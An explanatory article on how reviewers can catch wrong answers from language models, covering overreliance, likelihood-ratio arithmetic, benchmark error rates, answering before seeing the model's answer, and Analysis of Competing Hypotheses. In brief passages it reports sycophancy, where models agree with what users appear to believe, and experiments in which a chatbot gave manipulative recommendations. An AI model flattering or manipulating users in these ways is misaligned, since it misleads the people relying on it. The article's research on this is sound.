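# What questions reviewers should ask to catch a model's wrong answer

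## What a review question has to do

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give wrong answers. Before an answer goes into a medical record, a legal filing or a piece of software, a reviewer usually has to decide whether to accept, reject or correct it. Reviewers rarely have time to redo the work, so they ask questions instead. Intelligence analysts, doctors and programmers were checking conclusions this way long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested some of their questions in controlled experiments. The evidence on whether the same questions work on AI answers is newer and less complete.

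A reviewer can make two mistakes: accepting a wrong answer, which is overreliance, or rejecting a right one, which is underreliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is a behavior, so an experimenter can observe and count it. Underreliance matters too, because a reviewer who rejected every answer would never overrely but would have no use for the model.

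Two biases make these errors more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to neglect information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes, including when looking up an answer online. Together, they may lead an editor to accept a model's date for a treaty on trust and then read a vague sentence in a history book as confirming it.

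Review questions can be put to the reviewer, to the model or to outside evidence, and this choice limits what they can find. Questions for the reviewer, such as "What would I have said?" or "What else could explain this?", take little effort and can break the habit of accepting answers automatically, especially as part of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. But they draw only on what the reviewer already knows. Questions for the model include "Are you sure?" and "What did you assume?" The model may draw on far more knowledge than the reviewer has, but the system that made the mistake also writes the reply. Questions settled by outside evidence, such as "Does the cited case exist?" or "Does the program run?", often take the longest to answer and depend least on the reviewer's opinion or the model's output. Many questions fit more than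 one group. For example, "What is your source?" goes to the model, but the answer is of little use until the reviewer opens the source.

Asking the question is also only the first step. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, distinguishes skepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can doubt an answer and not check it, check it and miss the error, or doubt it and use it anyway. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured the earlier steps, so when one finds that a prompt to be careful had no effect, it often cannot show which step failed.

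### The three fields

Intelligence analysts assess things that other people are trying to hide, such as whether a government is building a weapon or who ordered an attack. An analyst or a team writes a judgement based on incomplete and sometimes deceptive reports, and colleagues and managers review it before it reaches officials. Many agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures that analysts use to test their own conclusions. In one of these, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts use a table to rate each piece of evidence against each rival explanation. Analysts get poor feedback on their judgements because the truth may come out years later or never, a single outcome does not refute a judgement that something was "likely", and a warning can prevent the event it predicted.

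In clinical diagnosis, the reviewer checks an explanation of a patient's symptoms. The reviewer is often the doctor who made the diagnosis, though a specialist or a colleague may take a second look. The review usually starts with the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors learn whether they were right from later tests, the response to treatment and occasionally an autopsy. This feedback is imperfect because patients who get worse may go to a different hospital, and some patients may recover despite a wrong diagnosis.

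Code review has the best conditions of the three. A programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared program. The reviewer can see the whole change, run it, and usually ask its author to explain it. Automated tests can expose a mistake within minutes, and a crash can expose one within days, although a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

Reviewers can learn which of their questions work if they find out quickly whether the model's answers were right. How quickly they find out depends on the task. A reviewer who asks a model for a sorting function will soon know whether it sorts, while one who asks for a reading of a foreign government's intentions may, like an intelligence analyst, wait years to learn whether it was right, or never learn.

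### How a model differs from a colleague

Most of these questions originated in reviews of human work, and some depend on the author being human. A programmer asked "Why did you do it this way?" can usually remember, if imperfectly. A model asked the same question generates new text from the conversation so far. Its reply may defend the answer sensibly without describing how the model arrived at it, and the model may have no access to that process. If the model withdraws its answer when challenged, that is also only weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues list mistaken backtracking under challenge among the known quirks of conversational models, so the original answer may have been correct.

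Reviewers also lose style as a clue when a model wrote the work. In human work, vague terms and clumsy explanations sometimes reveal that an author doesn't know the subject well. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a model's correct and false responses can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence. Readers are slow to adjust to this, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which people mistook fluent or long output for accurate output. Asking "Does this sound like someone who knows the subject?" may have been a tolerable way to screen a colleague's memo, but it could be close to useless for a model's.

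A model's errors may also turn up in different places from a person's. A lawyer who handles a difficult point of contract law well is unlikely to have invented the cases in the footnotes, but courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-written documents with fabricated citations. A reviewer who spends most of the time on the hard parts, where a human colleague would slip, can miss an error in an easy part. Knowing a system's weak spots seems to help. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment across three domains in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail.

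### Scoring a question

To compare questions, it helps to treat each one as a test that either flags an answer as suspect or lets it pass. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the question flags. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a flag should move the reviewer's opinion:

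posterior odds of error = prior odds of error × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model gives W wrong answers and R right ones. The prior odds that an answer is wrong, before anyone asks the review question, are W/R. A question with hit rate h and false alarm rate f flags hW wrong answers and fR right ones. The posterior odds, or the odds that a flagged answer is wrong, are therefore (hW)/(fR), which is the prior odds times h/f.

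If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a question that flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones will flag 6 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so 25% of the 24 flagged answers are wrong. The formula gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 9 times a likelihood ratio of 3 give odds of 1 to 3. Of the 76 answers that pass, 4 are wrong, or about 5%.

If the model improves and only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same question flags 6 wrong answers and 198 right ones. The reviewer now has to investigate 34 flagged answers for each error found, up from four. The question is as good as before, but errors are rarer, and a reviewer who keeps getting false alarms has good reason to stop taking the flags seriously.

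A question with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones, because it flags both equally often. A standing notice that the model can make mistakes has a ratio of 1, since it appears beside every answer. It might still make people more careful in general, but the evidence for that is weak. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, such a notice did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The likelihood ratio also does not measure what share of the errors a question catches. A question that flags 6% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones also has a ratio of 3, but it misses 94% of the errors.

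How much adding questions makes up for a mediocre one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a second question also flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and its flags are independent of the first question's among both wrong answers and right answers. The likelihood ratio for two flags is then 3 × 3 = 9. In the batch of 100, an answer with two flags is wrong half the time. On average, 8.4 of the 10 errors get at least one flag, but so do about 32 of the right answers, up from 18.

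If the second question flags exactly the same answers as the first, the reviewer has done twice the work and is still at 25%, with the same 4 errors getting through. If the two questions catch the same errors but raise different false alarms, the second helps to clear right answers but doesn't catch any of the 4 errors that the first missed. "Is this plausible?" and "Does this sound right to me?" probably overlap almost completely, since the reviewer answers both from the same impression. Running the code or opening the source is more likely to catch something new.

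### How often current models answer wrongly

The prior odds depend on the task and on the model, and current models differ a great deal. One source of figures is a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The model has no search engine or other tools and is told to abstain unless it is confident. A second model grades the responses. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is graded correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect, while saying "I don't know" counts as no attempt.

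The test's best-known result, the "hallucination rate", measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

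A reviewer needs a different number, the chance that the answer under review is wrong. The reviewer can calculate it for some models because the firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and has a net score of 54, so it answered about 4% or 5% of all the questions wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark's page, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply that about 65% were right and 17% wrong. The table leaves out partially correct answers, and its last column applies the example question with a likelihood ratio of 3.

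| Model | Right, % of questions | Wrong, % of questions | Chance that a given answer is wrong | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4–5 | 7% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 21% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 24% | 49% |

So the model that gets the most questions right on this test also has the least reliable answers of the four, because it rarely abstains. A flag on one of its answers is right about half the time, compared with one time in nine for a flag on one of Gemini 4 Argon's. These figures assume that the question's hit and false alarm rates are the same for every model, which may well be false, since the few errors of a cautious model could be the subtle ones.

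These figures come from difficult questions and models without tools, so models probably do better in everyday work with a search engine. The figures also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, and the best net score was 4.8. In October 2026 the best score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) had made the question set harder by removing questions that were too easy for models.

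### When people review AI answers

In experiments from the early 2020s, a fallible model and a fallible reviewer mostly did not cover for each other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

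That average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

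Likelihood ratios help explain the hotel figures. Suppose that a participant's only review question is "Do I disagree?", and that people's mistakes are independent of the AI's. A review is either fake or genuine, so the participant disagrees with 55% of the AI's wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A disagreement therefore raises the probability that the AI is wrong only from 27% to 31%. The participant should still go with the AI, because overruling it is more likely to replace a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A reviewer who knows less than the model needs a question that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones better than "Do I disagree?" does.

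In the pooled data, two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it state its confidence, had no significant effect on how well the human-AI combination performed. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. None of the experiments used a current-generation model, so the effect sizes are best read as describing earlier models.

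Newer work has not overturned the main result. In a 2025 interview, MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, the researcher Alex Moehring discusses experiments that gave AI to people checking facts and to radiologists, again with disappointing results. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten clinical scenarios and what to do about it. The participants did no better than people using their usual resources, and they did worse than the same models working alone, because much of the information the models could provide was lost in the conversation.

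Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in the output of a chatbot built on GPT-4 to see what people do during such conversations. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 participants who used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Participants who let few of the errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start, work more on their own after verifying a response, and edit what they pasted. Those who let many through copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a false response, asked the chatbot a follow-up question about it, and then adopted the response anyway. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show whether teaching the second group the first group's habits would have helped.

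## Answering before seeing the model's answer

Asking "What would I have answered?" gives a reviewer a second opinion from their own knowledge only if they answer before reading the model's answer. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a lease lets the tenant leave early. With only the lease, the reviewer has to read every clause about leaving. If the model has already written "yes, under clause 14", the reviewer will probably turn to clause 14, find wording that could mean yes, and stop before reaching the later clause that cancels it. If the reviewer only then asks what they would have answered, they may well sincerely say "yes".

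Psychologists call part of this effect anchoring, which means that people start from the first figure or verdict they see and adjust too little. It can cause errors in judgments that people find easy on their own. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and some participants received advice from a simulated AI. On the patterns where the advice was wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time, compared with 32% and 35% for the two groups with the AI.

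Many systems in use show the machine's answer first anyway. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its estimate and either confirm or modify it, so they never record a judgment of their own. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Anchoring may not be the only reason they rarely disagree, since a second person has to approve any change, which makes confirming easier.

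### From diagnosis to AI interfaces

Having people think before they see an answer is an old idea in medicine. Many diagnostic errors come from bias or from putting the facts together badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. One response is to teach doctors about bias. Another is to use a cognitive forcing function at the moment of decision, such as a pause before settling on a diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative.

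Training people to avoid cognitive errors has a mixed record. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors diagnosed written cases more accurately, and a study in which teaching forcing strategies to medical students did not reduce their errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision worked better than teaching.

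Buçinca and colleagues then tried such steps on AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary versions of the task, participants saw the suggestion immediately. The three forcing versions worked as follows:

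- Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

On questions the AI got wrong, participants found the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with a forcing step. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. They also cut the share of participants who went along with the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

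Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, participants were about as accurate at finding the ingredient with forcing steps (57%) as without them (56%). The steps probably made participants less accurate when the AI was right, which offset some of the gain when it was wrong. Participants also rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them.

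Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when people can use a real chatbot without having to answer first. They used seven puzzles that each tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

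In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, following 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

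In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the assistant, this raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted more than half. The experiments show that people accept wrong answers, but none had a group that answered first, so they don't test whether answering first helps.

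### What a disagreement tells the reviewer

Once the reviewer has written down an answer, the next step is to compare it with the model's. Take a set of yes/no questions on which the reviewer is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38

The model answers 20 of 100 questions wrong. The reviewer gets 14 of those 20 right and so disagrees with the model, which is a hit rate of 70%. The reviewer also disagrees on 24 of the 80 questions the model gets right, because the reviewer's own answer is wrong, which is a false alarm rate of 30%. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

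So the model is wrong in 14 of the 38 disagreements, or 37%. As in the earlier example of fake hotel reviews, overruling the model at every disagreement would make the result worse, lowering the score from 80 to 70. But a reviewer who could settle all 38 correctly, by opening a source or running the code, would score 94. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the model's answer, but not to reject it without checking. Comparing answers will never reveal the remaining 6 errors, because the reviewer and the model both got those questions wrong.

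As with any review question, a flag is weaker evidence of a mistake when mistakes are rarer. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would be wrong in only 11% of disagreements.

The model's and the reviewer's errors are rarely independent, because a question that is hard for the model is often hard for the reviewer too. The table keeps the reviewer at 70% and the model at 80%, and varies only how many of the model's errors the reviewer shares.

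| | Independent errors (reviewer shares 30%) | Reviewer shares 50% | Reviewer shares 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Chance the model is wrong after a disagreement | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Chance the model is wrong after an agreement | 10% | 14% | 20% |

In the last column, the reviewer is as competent as before, but comparing answers is almost useless. When the reviewer and the model agree, the chance that the model is wrong stays at about 20%. The comparison may even do harm if the reviewer takes agreement as confirmation.

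Real data fall between the first two columns. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time on average. People judging alone disagreed with a wrong AI on 13% of all cases and with a right AI on 21%. They therefore disagreed with about 57% of the AI's wrong answers (the hit rate) and about 27% of its right ones (the false alarm rate), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. People were right on about 69% of cases overall, so they would have caught about 69% of the AI's mistakes if their errors had been independent of the AI's.

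The puzzles that Shaw and Nave used are a harder case, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people were most likely to give themselves. If everyone who failed a puzzle unaided gave the tempting answer, someone answering first would disagree with 46% of the assistant's wrong answers and 54% of its right ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.85, so a disagreement would be slight evidence that the assistant was right. Answering first could still help if the disagreement made the person check the sum, since a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20.

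Reviewers who answer first catch more errors when a question has many possible answers. Two people who are both wrong about a date will usually give different dates, so the reviewer can catch an error without knowing the right answer. In the original example, if the reviewer's wrong answers never matched the model's, the reviewer would disagree with all 20 of the model's errors and still disagree with only 24 of its right answers. When the two disagreed, the chance that the model was wrong would rise from 37% to 45%.

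### What people do after they disagree

The arithmetic depends on reviewers keeping their first answer after they see the model's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Participants also saw a verdict on each case from a fictitious AI, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Half judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other half saw the verdict first.

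When the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were accurate, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its verdict. But those who judged first then saw the verdict too and had to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Only 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's verdict, while 32 settled on "medium", as if compromising between the evidence and the verdict.

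A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. On the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave ratings closer to the evidence. Once both groups had seen the AI's verdicts, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were accurate on all three. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen with a different result. People predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial were most accurate when they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it.

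People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with the AI's advice kept their own answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right.

Both problems are reasons to have someone other than the reviewer settle the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues propose a human auditor or committee. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and the AI answered separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke any tie. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In one dataset of expert dermatologists, the procedure raised accuracy by 3 points, while adding explanations to the AI's advice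 did not help.

This result is less encouraging than it looks for a reviewer trying to catch wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreak procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. On these averages, the second person gets about 21 of every 34 disagreements right, which is about the same as always siding with the AI.

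The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order. Berger and colleagues built the procedure from recorded judgments, and in some of the datasets the people who received advice had answered first too. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer would be a more direct test.

### Where answering first falls short

Forcing steps have also failed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vejandla and colleagues tested three of them on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI recommendations. None reduced the bias in people's decisions, and the failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

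One possible explanation is that the participants already leaned the same way as the AI. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen, in which people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. If a reviewer shares the model's prejudice, the answer they write down first will match the model's and won't alert them to the error. The last column of the table shows the same problem, caused by a hard question rather than a social bias.

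Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran a trial in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that made manipulative recommendations. Participants who got no warning followed 72% of these recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. Participants who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and responding to a warning is not the same as answering before seeing the model's answer. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that making people do more work always makes them more careful.

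Answering first worked well in a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) teamed 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 81%. A team that always picked the right AI answer when there was one, but added no answers of its own, would have scored 78%. The players switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.5% of cases.

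Teams missed 3.7% of their chances to take a right answer from an AI overall, but about 60% when one of the AIs backed their wrong first answer. Agreement is usually good evidence in trivia, because two independent guesses rarely land on the same wrong name, but question writers had made these questions difficult for both people and AI, so some of them probably had a wrong answer that attracted both. The confidence scores didn't help either, since teams that relied on them were right only 52% of the time. Because every team answered first, we can't tell from the tournament how the players would have done if they had seen the AI's answers at the start.

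### When a reviewer can use the question

Answering first helps only if the reviewer can do better than guessing. On yes/no questions with independent errors, the likelihood ratio depends only on the reviewer's accuracy. It is 9 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, 2.3 for one who is right 70% of the time, and 1 for one who is guessing. In one dataset reanalysed by Berger and colleagues, people could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only 51% of the time, while the AI managed 87%. In three versions of that task, people who saw the AI's prediction with supporting information did better than the tiebreak procedure, because the tiebreaker was barely better than chance.

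Trying to answer first can at least show reviewers that they have no view. In the trivia tournament, teams had no answer or little confidence in one about half the time. In those cases, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and it was right in 73%. A reviewer who writes "I don't know" has learned that they would be accepting the model's answer on trust. They will need outside evidence or another method, such as breaking the question into smaller ones.

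The reviewer's first answer also has to be specific enough to conflict with the model's. For example, "bacterial, and I would start antibiotics today" is more useful than "probably some risk of infection", which is compatible with almost any answer. For a long report, a reviewer could write down the main conclusion and one or two figures they expect, with a reason for each. The reasons give the reviewer something to check besides the two answers.

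Reviewers who write their own prompts can write down their answer before submitting the prompt, but they should keep it out of the prompt. Models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy, so a model that has seen the reviewer's answer no longer provides an independent one. If the model produces output without being asked, as in a system that drafts a diagnosis for every scan, the software has to hide the draft until the reviewer has committed to an answer. It should also keep that answer on record, so that a reviewer who drifts from it can see where they started.

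## Asking what else could be true

A reviewer who answers the question before reading the model's answer has one alternative to compare with it. Asking "What else could be true?" can produce several, and a reviewer can ask it even after reading the model's answer and finding it convincing.

Suppose an online shop's sales fell by a fifth in March, and a model attributes the drop to a price rise on 1 March. Its evidence is that sales fell straight after the rise and that customers complained about the new prices. Both facts are correct, so checking them won't reveal a problem. But a broken payment page that week would also have reduced sales, and some customers would probably still have complained about the prices. A reviewer who thinks of this possibility has a reason to check sales of products whose prices didn't change.

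The likelihood ratio works for evidence as well as for review questions. Say the reviewer is 80% confident in the price explanation, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the only alternative is the broken page. They then find that products with unchanged prices sold just as badly. If that result had a 10% chance under the price explanation and a 90% chance with a broken page, the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The odds fall to 4 to 9, and the reviewer's confidence falls to 31%.

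A reviewer who asks what else could be true may not think of the right alternative, or may think of it and misjudge how well it fits. Trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) mostly test how people weigh alternatives they already have, while trials of diagnosis lists also test how people come up with alternatives themselves.

### The eight steps of ACH

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, developed ACH because he thought most analysts picked the answer they suspected was right, looked for information to support it, and stopped there. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

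1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds. If there are more than seven, group some of them together.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each hypothesis.
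4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few pieces of evidence that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
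8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought the third step differed most from how analysts naturally work. His example is whether Iraq would retaliate for the United States' 1993 bombing of its intelligence headquarters. In his invented table, Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is more useful, because it is more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate than if it isn't.

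The second step also helps with claims that there is no evidence for something. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any evidence if India was hiding its preparations. When a model writes that there is no evidence of an interaction between two drugs, a reviewer can similarly ask whether we could expect to see evidence if the drugs did interact. If nobody has studied the two drugs together, the statement may be true but offer little reassurance.

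### Counting only the evidence against

In later versions of ACH, analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative ratings and choose the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. Heuer concentrates on the negatives because anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis, while clear evidence against one is harder to find.

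The rule can produce odd results. The ratings in this table are a published example, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Chance of seeing it if A is true | Chance of seeing it if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 20% | 40% |

Under ACH, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B wins. The scores don't count supporting evidence, even though four of the five pieces of evidence fit A very well and only one gives B any support.

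Bayesian updating uses all five rows by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Assuming the pieces are independent, the chance of seeing all five is about 0.082 if A is true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.030 if B is true (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). The evidence therefore favours A by about 2.7 to 1, and a reviewer who began with no preference should now be 73% confident in A.

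The starting odds matter too. If explanations like B are four times as common as explanations like A, the same evidence leaves A at 41%. ACH has no step for these base rates. It would lead to the right hypothesis in this case, but only by luck.

The totals also depend on how freely an analyst uses the extreme ratings. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against A and three count more strongly against B. They all rate each of the five pieces at −1, which gives A a total of −5. The first analyst rates each of the three pieces at −2, which gives B −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which gives a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and rates all three at −1, which gives B −3, and prefers B.

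Heuer's account is more flexible than the rule. He describes the count of negatives as a rough ranking and tells analysts to make the decision themselves rather than take it from the table. He also suggests replacing the ratings with the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is the probability used in Bayesian updating.

### What happened when analysts used ACH

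*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, trained in ACH for half a day and then used it on a test problem. The rest used whatever approach they liked.

The problem described four invented tribes that made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. For each tribe, the analysts knew what percentage of people had each of 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language. They also knew which of these attributes a captured man had, and had to judge which tribe he came from. Bayesian updating gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely tribe.

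Nine of the 25 analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 who answered without it. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes differed from the Bayesian ones by an average of 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, which was not a significant difference. Random numbers would have differed by 0.33.

ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. Among analysts who used it, ratings of each attribute's usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with its actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts in the ACH group whose ratings were better were no more accurate about the tribe. They seem to have learned which evidence mattered without learning how to combine it.

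A simple arithmetic correction helped more. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. The researchers made the smallest adjustments that brought each analyst's total to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they took five points off each. Across both groups, this reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and the ACH group became about as accurate as the other group.

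Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 0.09, and averaging those of just two or three analysts achieved most of that gain. Some of the gain came from extreme numbers cancelling out, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it didn't do for random numbers.

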